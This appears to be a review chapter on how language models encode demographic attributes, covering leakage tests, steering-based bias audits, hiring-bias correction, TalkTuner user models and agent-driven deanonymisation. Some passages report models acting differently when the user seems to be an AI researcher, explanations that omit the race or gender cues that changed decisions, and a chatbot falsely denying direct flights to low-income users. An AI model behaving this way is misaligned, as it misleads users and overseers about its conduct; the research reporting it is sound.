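The score of 0.203 is only a small improvement, since the last-token vector started just a few points above chance. The 95% interval for that score runs from 0.188 to 0.219. The same version of the model scored 0.223 on the validation data, so the difference between the two samples was about as large as the improvement.

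It is uncertain for the same reason whether leakage returns with further training. This is plausible because later training can rearrange a representation after the race classifier has shaped it. In another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, leakage rose from 0.200 to 0.222 with one setting of $\lambda$ but didn't return with another. An engineer should therefore repeat the test after the last training step.

The evidence about the pooled vector is much stronger. This vector leaked far more information about race than the last-token vector, and protecting the last token did not visibly reduce the leakage. Even training aimed directly at the pooled vector left the accuracy of predicting race from it at 0.308. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging combines hints about race from many parts of the note, which makes them harder to remove.

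The contrast was even larger for gender, where chance is 0.50. SurfaceLoRA reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 0.769 to 0.700 on the last-token vector, but accuracy on the pooled vector stayed at 0.995. Gender was probably so easy to read because every note in the dataset has a section for the patient's sex. A hospital that tested the last-token vector and then stored pooled vectors for search would have exposed the gender of nearly every patient.

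Removing race from a stored vector does not remove it from the text the model writes. The summaries also leaked race, although fewer than 1% of them named a racial or ethnic group. An attacker trained on the clinicians' own summaries predicted race equally well, so the hints are probably in the medical content, such as other illnesses, medications and social history.

### What each leakage test can show

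No single test covers all of these failures, so an auditor needs to know which vector the system exports, who will receive it and what else the recipient will know.

| Test | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser | The eraser did what its formula requires | Anything about new people, nonlinear attackers or leakage within task groups |
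| Linear probe on new people | How well that probe can predict the attribute | What nonlinear attackers or attackers who know the task's answer can predict |
| Several nonlinear attackers on new people | How well these attackers can infer the attribute from the vector alone | Whether they use more than the task's answer reveals, or what untried attackers could do |
| Comparison with the imputation ceiling | Conditional leakage, if the attack scores above the ceiling | That there is no conditional leakage, if the attack scores below it |
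| Attack among people with the same task answer | Conditional leakage that the tested attackers can use | Leakage to other attackers, or in one group if the auditor reports only the average |
| Predicting the attribute from the system's answers or text | What recipients of the output can infer | What the stored vectors reveal |
| Any of these tests on one exported vector | Leakage from that vector in that version of the model | Leakage from other layers, other tokens, pooled vectors or later versions |

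## Testing and correcting biased decisions through model internals

As the experiment with sign-off names showed, a model can encode gender without using it. Suppose a toy model represents each résumé as two numbers, one for experience and one for gender. Gender has no effect if the hiring score equals the experience number, but it does if the score also includes a tenth of the gender number. A probe that predicts gender from the gender number is equally accurate in both cases. Comparing the average scores of real women and men doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because one group may have more experience. To tell them apart, an auditor has to change the gender number, leave the experience number alone and see whether the score changes.

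### Encoding an attribute and using it

Jackson and colleagues made no such change when they probed for nationality, and they say their results show only that the information is recoverable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes "amnesic probing", a 2021 method in which researchers erase a property from the representations and check whether the model's predictions change. Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding to a representation along an attribute direction while the model runs.

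The results of such tests depend on the direction used for steering. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from the representations of Llama 2 7B. Earlier research had found a direction that changes the year the model gives, so if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the probe has found the wrong direction. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights tended to find directions that predict the year well but barely affect the model's answer. An auditor who steered along one of these directions would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the attribute.

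The part of a model that encodes an attribute most accurately may be the wrong place to intervene. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral 7B predict how groups such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats answer opinion surveys. In one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, the distances between its representations of the groups matched the differences between their real answers fairly well. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by only about 0.004, compared with an average error of 0.37.

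Robbani then copied representations from one group's prompt into another's. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology, which the model arranged poorly. Copying layer 11 produced 42% of the shift caused by replacing the whole identity. For education and income, which the model arranged well, no single layer had a reliable effect. For race and religion, copying only the accurate attention head moved predictions in the wrong direction. These tests changed one layer at a time in one model, so copies of the information in other layers may have hidden some effects.

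An attribute that has no effect on one task may still affect another. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of its answers did. The same representations affected the model's behaviour in other tasks, so a test of reading level alone would have underestimated the problem.

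### How a white-box sensitivity audit works

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned steering into an audit procedure. A black-box audit changes only the input, for example by replacing "he" with "she", and compares the outputs. A white-box audit can also read or change the model's internals. They argue that white-box auditing is necessary because text can signal gender through far more words than anyone could test one by one.

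The auditor first decides where the model will be used and which attributes must not influence it, then writes test cases that leave those attributes out. The technical part has four steps:

1. Extract a direction. Run the model on texts that suggest the attribute to different degrees, such as sentences about stereotypically feminine and masculine traits. Subtract the average representation of neutral texts, then weight each text by how much more probable the model considers one group than the other. Unlike an ordinary difference in means, this relies on the model's own associations instead of human labels.
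2. Move each test case to a neutral point by removing its component along the direction, measured from the neutral average.
3. Steer the case from one end of the attribute to the other and record the decision at each point.
4. Fit a straight line to the decisions and take its slope.

Steps 2 and 3 together change a representation $h$ to

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction as a vector of length 1, and $\rho$ is the case's projection onto it. The vector $v$ points the same way, but the researchers scale it so that values of $\lambda$ between −1 and 1 cover the range of signals the model gives on a set of validation texts. They vary $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

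The toy résumé at (4, 6) from the first section has its neutral point at (3.22, 4.96). Suppose that $v$ is (1.5, 2), which takes a résumé from the midpoint to the average projection for women at $\lambda = 1$ and for men at $\lambda = -1$. Steering then moves the toy résumé from its neutral point to (4.72, 6.96) at $\lambda = 1$ and to (1.72, 2.96) at $\lambda = -1$. If the model gives a 52% chance of an interview at $\lambda = 1$, 50% at the neutral point and 48% at $\lambda = -1$, the slope is 2 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$. The auditor compares this slope with a threshold below which the effect counts as negligible.

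### What the audit found

Cyberey and colleagues tested three general models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, and added a specialised model for three of the four tasks:

| Task | What the model sees | What it decides | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | One utterance by the defendant, in African American Language or mainstream white English | Convict or acquit; life sentence or death penalty | Saul-7B |
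| Credit | The profile of a loan applicant, from a German dataset of 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Fin-Llama3 |
| University admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name | Admit or reject | None |
| Medicine | A medical exam question about a patient | One of four answers | Med-Llama3 |

In the admissions and medical tasks, most models showed gaps of less than one percentage point in the black-box test and similarly low scores under steering, so the method doesn't report bias everywhere. The trial task produced the largest disagreement. These are the scores for conviction, in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants:

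| Model | Black-box, dialect only | Black-box, race stated | Steering, direction from dialect | Steering, second race direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the black-box test found a gap of about 3 points between two groups. Under steering, the fitted line rose by about 20 points per unit of $\lambda$, or about 39 points across the full range from −1 to 1. The gap and the slope are in different units, so they are not directly comparable.

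Saul-7B's score of 20 also depends heavily on the chosen direction. The first race direction came from pairs of sentences in the two dialects. The second came from texts that people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race, and it gave a score of about 5. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the difference to the directions coming from different layers with different scaling. For the other three models, the two directions gave scores within about half a point of each other, which is much better evidence that their decisions respond to race.

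When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants 6 to 15 points less often. The researchers point out that the two black-box tests often contradict each other, whereas the two steering tests agree on the direction of the bias. They suggest that the models often associate a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. Another possible explanation is that training against discrimination affects how the models respond to an explicit mention of race but not to a hint. In either case, the steering score does not predict how the models would treat a defendant whose file states their race.

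Stating race also revealed gaps that steering missed. In the admissions task, Qwen2.5 accepted Black applicants 3.18 points more often than white applicants when the application stated their race, but its steering scores were only 0.88 and 0.14. Auditors therefore need both kinds of test.

### Checking the audit against ordinary inputs

The strongest support for the method comes from the credit task. Stating the applicant's gender changed Llama 3.1's average prediction of bad credit by only 0.69 points, in women's favour, while steering gave a score of 5.11 in the same direction. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names to test whether ordinary text could produce a larger gap.

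When at least 60% of a name's bearers were of one sex, the gap was 0.54 points. It rose to 1.26 points with names that were at least 90% male or female, and to 4.26 with names that belonged almost entirely to one sex. Strong cues in real text could therefore also trigger the sensitivity that steering had revealed. In Fin-Llama3, both names and steering favoured women, although stating gender had favoured men. But most of Llama's increase appeared only with the names most exclusive to one sex, which could also differ in other ways, such as ethnic origin. For Qwen2.5, names produced a smaller gap than stating gender did.

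To check whether steering disturbed other information, the researchers also calculated how much of the variation in credit predictions each of the other variables, such as credit history, explained on its own. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating gender and 0.07 for adding names. This suggests that steering largely preserved the influence of credit history, but it doesn't prove that the direction contains only gender information. If the direction also contained some information about wealth, steering could improve everyone's predicted credit by the same amount without changing any of the shares.

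### What steering measures

The slope measures how strongly a decision responds to an internal signal. The gap between real groups also depends on how far apart the groups are on that signal. If the response is linear,

$$\text{gap between groups} \approx \text{slope} \times \text{difference in } \lambda$$

For Llama 3.1 in the credit task, a gap of 0.69 and a slope of 5.11 imply that stating gender shifts the signal by about 0.14 units, a small part of the range from −1 to 1. This would explain how the black-box gap can be small even though the decision is sensitive to gender. The formula fails for trials where the prompt stated race. There, the gap and the slope have opposite signs, so one direction cannot capture all of race's effect on the decisions.

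Like erasure, steering can move a representation to a place that no real input would reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which natural representations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They found similar departures in language models after several common interventions, including one that uses mean differences. The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate parts of the model that real inputs leave inactive, and the decision may then change for reasons unrelated to normal use.

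Cyberey and colleagues limit this risk by keeping $\lambda$ within the range they measured on validation texts. They acknowledge that those texts may not resemble the cases in a real audit, and that their method assumes the attribute lies along a straight line. The method adds the same shift at every token, although a résumé may reveal gender in only a few places. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along the curved region where natural representations lie, instead of along a straight line.

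The size of the push matters even more in a study of mortgage decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved about 27% of applications in each group. The name changed the decision in just 22 pairs, favouring the White applicant in 12 and the Black applicant in 10.

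The researchers then calculated the average difference between the paired representations at each layer and added multiples of it to the model's representations. In some middle layers, shifting White applicants' representations towards the "Black" end by 40 times this difference turned nearly all of 32 approvals into refusals. Shifts in the other direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, Black applicants' decisions changed most. The researchers conclude that a model with fair outputs can still contain racial information that can change its decisions.

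But the smallest push they tested was already five times the difference that a name makes, which they measured at roughly 1% of the size of a representation. A push of 40 times that difference is about 40% of the representation's size. The experiment therefore shows what the model would do with a signal far stronger than any applicant's name produces. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering left the two permitted answers with less than half of the total probability, which suggests that it disrupted the model rather than changed its judgement.

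Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group as a control, and these changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that race matters more than an arbitrary change of name, but the same-race differences were also much shorter. Because the researchers' formula multiplies every difference by the same factor, the control used weaker pushes. A fairer comparison would give all the pushes the same length.

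### Correcting hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested models for hiring bias and then corrected it. They asked models whether to interview an applicant, changing only the name and pronouns on each résumé, and tried four instructions against discrimination. When the prompts were short and simplified, the models treated Black and white applicants almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview recommendations rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test, averaged over the four instructions, was about 12 points.

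Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning first made the gap disappear, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the demographic details, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Instructions also failed in a Japanese setting, where *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

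To correct the open models, Karvonen and Marks used the race and gender directions from their synthetic scenarios. At every token in every layer, they moved the representation to the midpoint between the groups:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(u_d^\top v - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

The sum covers race and gender, $u_d$ is the direction for each, and $b_d$ is the projection of the midpoint. This edit is affine, meaning it combines a linear change with a fixed shift. The shift matters because a projection of zero is rarely neutral. In the toy example, women average 8.4 along the gender direction and men 3.4, so setting the projection to zero would move a résumé far from both groups. When the researchers set it to zero in real models, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

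The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test of the four open models, and usually to less than 1. That includes the tests with college affiliations and with selective hiring, where gaps had reached 7.6 points before the edit. The effect on general ability, which the researchers measured with a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, was small except in Gemma 3 12B:

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Average acceptance rate with realistic details, before → after |
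|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Bias correction cannot fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks say it is the main reason acceptance rates changed. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to the higher group's rate increases the average by only 6 points, but Gemma's average rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer would therefore have to check how strict the edited model is overall, as well as the gap between groups.

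Other attempts at internal correction have had more mixed results. According to Karvonen and Marks, a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models by removing several dimensions related to race, but the correction often failed with other prompts. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants and only men and women, so their results don't show what the edit does to bias involving age, disability or other ethnic groups.

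### Which group the models favour

Every significant gap that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. They suspected the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found the same direction in most recent models. In June 2026 they published an audit of fourteen models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in having a name typical of Black or White Americans. A separate test compared men and women in thirteen of the models. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

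| Model | Racial gap in callbacks | Gender gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. The pattern fits this explanation, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about other models of that generation.

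Average gaps can also hide how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Changing the name altered its decision in 3,643 pairs, about 15%, but most of these changes cancelled out in the average because they went in both directions. The model called back only the candidate with the White name in roughly 1,460 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 2,180. A correction that closes the average gap could still leave many individual decisions dependent on a name.

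*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) uses a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments as its main benchmark for human hiring decisions. In the meta-analysis, the discrimination ratio, where 1 means equal treatment, was 0.68 for Black applicants, 0.59 for disabled applicants and 1.04 for women. Recent models often show the opposite racial bias from human employers.

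The direction of the bias also depends on what the model has to decide. Keita and colleagues found that models gave men higher salary estimates. When they repeated part of the test with identical descriptions of both candidates, a male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that pay suggestions favoured men. An employer's model could therefore invite women more often but recommend paying them less.

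An advantage of moving representations to a midpoint is that the engineer doesn't need to know which group the model favours. Steering every decision towards women instead, on the assumption that models favour men, would widen the gap in most of the newer models Gao and colleagues tested.

### When removing an attribute is the wrong remedy

Some decisions should depend on a sensitive attribute. A patient's sex can affect which diagnosis is most likely, so a medical model that ignored it could give worse advice. Before requiring models to give the same answers for women and men, Cyberey and colleagues discarded exam questions where biological sex could affect the outcome. A hospital cannot exclude such cases, so it would need an edit to the model that applies only to decisions where sex is irrelevant.

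In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether this kind of selective correction is possible. They asked Gemma 2 9B to match names with races and genders, which requires knowledge of the groups, and to match professions with races and genders, which invites stereotypes. They switched off selected features from a sparse autoencoder. The best selections reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at matching names. The model can therefore use partly separate features for recognising a group and for stereotyping it. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about race and ethnicity, attributing bias to how a model uses this information in a particular task.

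Shan and Mueller found that the better way to choose features depended on the bias. For race and gender, they had more success with features that strongly affected the model's answer than with features that only occurred together with a group. For the level of education that the model associated with each profession, the second kind worked better. Removing the first kind could make the answers more biased, and in one case it increased the measure of education bias by 75.5%.

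An organisation may also need to know about an attribute to correct a disadvantage. Suppose that a timed test understates the ability of applicants with dyslexia by five points, and an employer wants to accept everyone with an ability of at least 70. The employer would have to add five points to these applicants' scores. A model that cannot identify who has dyslexia will apply the same cutoff to everyone, and so unfairly reject dyslexic applicants whose ability is between 70 and 75.

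A similar conflict arises with an instruction Karvonen and Marks tested, which was to check whether a job requirement was necessary or might needlessly exclude particular groups. A model needs some understanding of those groups to do this, and an edit that neutralises race and gender in every layer could interfere with that understanding. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) instead finds neurons related to knowledge about bias and strengthens them while the model runs, which leaves the model able to recognise the groups that bias affects.

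## Inferring attributes and treating people differently

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about flights to Hawaii. The company running the chatbot could do three things with what it learns about her. It could infer an attribute, for example that she probably has a low income. It could identify her, which means working out who she is. Or it could target her, which means changing what she gets because of an attribute, for example by hiding the more expensive flights.

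Each act can happen without the others. A company can infer a user's age and never use it, or target a user by an income that she stated herself. Someone who matches two anonymous accounts to one person may not learn that person's gender. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish deducing attributes from text that doesn't state them from searching public sources for facts about a particular person. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment embedded in a web page. Such facts can help a thief answer password-recovery questions. They also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that less than 8% dealt with attribute inference, searches about individuals or leaks through AI agents.

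### TalkTuner

In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. This led Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg to ask whether chatbots have an internal model of gender (Weaver 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). With colleagues at Harvard, they looked for one in LLaMa2Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, and built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that displays its internal model of the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues 2024) describes the work.

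Real conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic class were hard to find, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900 conversations in which the model played a user with one of these attributes. GPT-4 then labelled the attribute from the text, and its labels matched the intended ones in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic class. The researchers excluded non-binary users because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

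They trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and used the representation of its last token. These probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the held-out conversations, depending on the attribute. For the control probes, they used the last token of the user's message, where the model starts to prepare its answer. These were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 95% for three of the attributes and 96% for age.

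To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered it along the probes' directions while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered one answer towards one group and a second towards a contrasting group, then asked GPT-4 to identify which was which. GPT-4 succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, so the probes that read the attribute best were again not the best at changing the model's behaviour.

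When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it falsely said that no direct flights were available. A user who received this answer would have no reason to suspect that someone with a higher apparent income would get a different one.

### How users reacted

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

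The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. TalkTuner's categories put everyone from 18 to 64 into one group and everyone with a degree into another. Answering "adult, college-educated, female" every time would therefore have been right in at least 82% of cases. The probes came close to that rate without information about who was taking part, which counts somewhat in their favor, but the study can't show how well they would separate people of different ages or levels of education.

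Most participants liked the dashboard. They rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 on average, and their wish to use its controls at 6.00. One preferred a visible user model to an invisible one, saying, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." Participants also found biases the researchers had not expected. When one asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and set his class to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants received longer and more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

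Some users wanted the chatbot to use their gender correctly rather than ignore it. A man who kept getting suggestions for dresses would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. Seven worried about privacy, and three of these feared that companies would use the inferences for targeted advertising. Weaver quotes a related example from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's AI sales assistant may have a good idea of how much a customer is ready to spend after chatting with them. Attendees at a 2025 workshop on TalkTuner raised the possibility that malicious actors could use such dashboards against users.

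The user and the car dealer would have the same information and controls, so what matters is who uses them and why. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked participants to rate three uses of each inference separately: by the AI platform to improve the conversation, by advertisers, and by third parties acting on the user's behalf.

### Counting words works as well as probing

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of TalkTuner's accuracy comes from the wording of the conversations. Garg trained classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences, without using a language model at all:

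| Attribute | Word counts alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Class | 96% | 97% | 95% | 97% |

Every reading probe scores within the 95% interval for the word-count classifier, and every control probe scores below that classifier. The first three columns therefore can't show that LLaMa2Chat represents anything about its user beyond the words in the conversation. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing habits rather than cues about the user.

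Garg points out that this doesn't prove the opposite either. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute, so any method would find it. The criticism also doesn't undermine the steering results, because the researchers left the text unchanged and the answers still differed.

### From scripted cues to real conversations

Implicit personalisation is when a chatbot adapts its answers to attributes the user has not stated. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied this with 14,000 simulated conversations and three open models. The simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or class, and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or remarks about their character. Some of these items are stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men.

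Probes trained on the introductions reached 100% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the introductions named the group. When users had not stated their gender or race, stereotypical items moved the probes' predictions towards the matching group. For some groups, this happened even when users had stated a different gender or race. In all three models, stereotypes led to assumptions that contradicted the user's stated gender. For example, Gemma 2 9B treated a man interested in clothing design as a woman.

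Writing style can also be a strong cue. In the August 2026 experiments in *It's How You Ask*, probes detected writing style far more reliably than the gender of a sign-off name, so a user who leaves out their name may be removing the weaker cue.

Probes trained on cues like these do poorly on natural text. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions about the writer of each of about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them from real chats. The models' answers served as labels, so the probes were trained to predict a model's answer about the user, whether or not it was correct. Probes trained on explicit cues had a macro F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural texts, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for probes trained on the natural texts.

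Predicting the model's guess is easier than predicting the truth. The probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on self-reported attributes in real conversations did poorly, as described earlier. In the same June 2026 study, the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess the attributes of users from 7,481 single conversations. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which is roughly the percentage of correct guesses:

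| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple rule on only two of seven attributes. It chose "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. In the models Holmov and colleagues studied, the average user vector similarly corresponds to a middle-income European man, although the probes assigned these labels with low confidence. A default towards men would make a user model more accurate for men than for women. The TalkTuner study found this pattern, but nobody has tested whether such a default explains it.

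These results come from single conversations. A service that remembers months of chats has much more information about a user, and accuracy in the TalkTuner study rose as conversations went on.

### Unequal advice without an inference

Topics can produce unequal answers without any inference about the user, as the first section explained. To measure differences between groups, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medical problems, law and politics to the end of real conversations, with 50 questions on each subject. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups was $360 on average and $571 at most, but recommended salaries varied by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups received different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of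 50.

Most of that variation came from what people had talked about. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and conversations about job searches to lower ones. The researchers compared pairs of users to separate the effect of the topic from that of the group. For Gemma 3 12B, these were the average differences in recommended salary between the two users:

| | Same group | Different groups |
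|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added $3 to $14 to the difference, while talking about different topics added $173 to $184. The model responds to the topic rather than the attribute, so this isn't targeting as defined above, but it can still disadvantage a group. Younger users, for example, ask more often about job searches and are on average told to ask for slightly less money.

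Steering along a gender or age direction would therefore do little to make such advice more equal. TalkTuner showed that pushing a model's internals hard towards one group clearly changes its answers, but these results show that the differences between groups are small in ordinary conversations. For now, the greater risk of unequal treatment through a user model probably comes from an operator who sets that model on purpose.

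### Identifying individuals

Group attributes alone rarely identify one person. Holmov and colleagues sorted users by gender, continent, education, political orientation and income, which gives 3 × 6 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 540 combinations. Even if every inference were correct, a service with 540 million users spread evenly across these combinations would have a million users in each.

Free text contains far more specific clues, such as an unusual job, a past employer or an opinion about a particular film. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents internet access and pseudonymous material. The agents identified, with high precision, users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's AI-led interviews. The researchers say this would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

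They then built three datasets for which they knew the right answers. One links Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, another links accounts across film communities on Reddit, and the last splits a Reddit user's history into earlier and later halves to test whether a system can match them. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the effort it once took to find pseudonymous users no longer protects them.

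The agents used ordinary text and needed no access to a model's internals. Anyone with a capable model and a search engine has similar tools.

When a model identifies a user, it can treat that person differently without anyone having asked it to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models can recognise some authors from their writing style alone. Some coding tools also put the user's email address in the model's context. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could report lower confidence about their own behaviour, become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and reason more often. The effects varied between models and between individuals.

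### How much does access to internals add?

Researchers who publish methods for locating attributes could defend themselves with a marginal-risk argument, which compares what a new tool makes possible with what people can do already. It has five premises:

1. Capable language models can infer attributes from text.
2. Anyone who can read a model's representations also has the text.
3. The representations contain nothing about the user that the text doesn't.
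4. A model will state what it has inferred if someone asks.
5. Anyone who wants a model to treat people differently can write an instruction in the prompt.

If all five are true, access to internals adds almost nothing to the risk.

**Inference from text.** Kimi's results show that asking a model to infer attributes works well when the text is full of cues and poorly in most single conversations. This limits the harm from prompting, but probes have no advantage here, since they also did poorly on the same conversations.

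**What representations contain.** A mathematical result, the data-processing inequality, supports the claim that representations add no information. If a model computes its representation $Z$ from the text $X$ alone, then for any attribute $A$

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;X)$$

The representation can't carry more information about the attribute than the text does. But the inequality describes an ideal observer who can extract all of that information, and real observers can't. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to answer questions about the user from a model's activations, and it outperformed asking the model directly. The attackers studied by Jayaraman and Evans also did better with neurons when they had only 50 records. Internals can therefore make information easier to extract, although Garg's word counts show that they don't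 always.

Once the model has processed a message, running a probe takes very little extra computation. In LLaMa2Chat 13B, a probe multiplies each of 5,120 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, while the model needs roughly 13 billion multiplications for every token it reads or writes. A company with millions of users could therefore run probes on every message at almost no extra cost, whereas asking the model about each user would be expensive. Word-count classifiers also need little computation, so the saving matters only where probes are more accurate than simple text classifiers.

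*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no demographic cues, and asked them to infer attributes of each question's author. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, and GPT-5 almost never did. When models guessed, they usually chose "male", "white", "urban" and "highly educated". Because the questions contained no evidence about their authors, the results measure models' willingness to guess but not their skill at inferring attributes.

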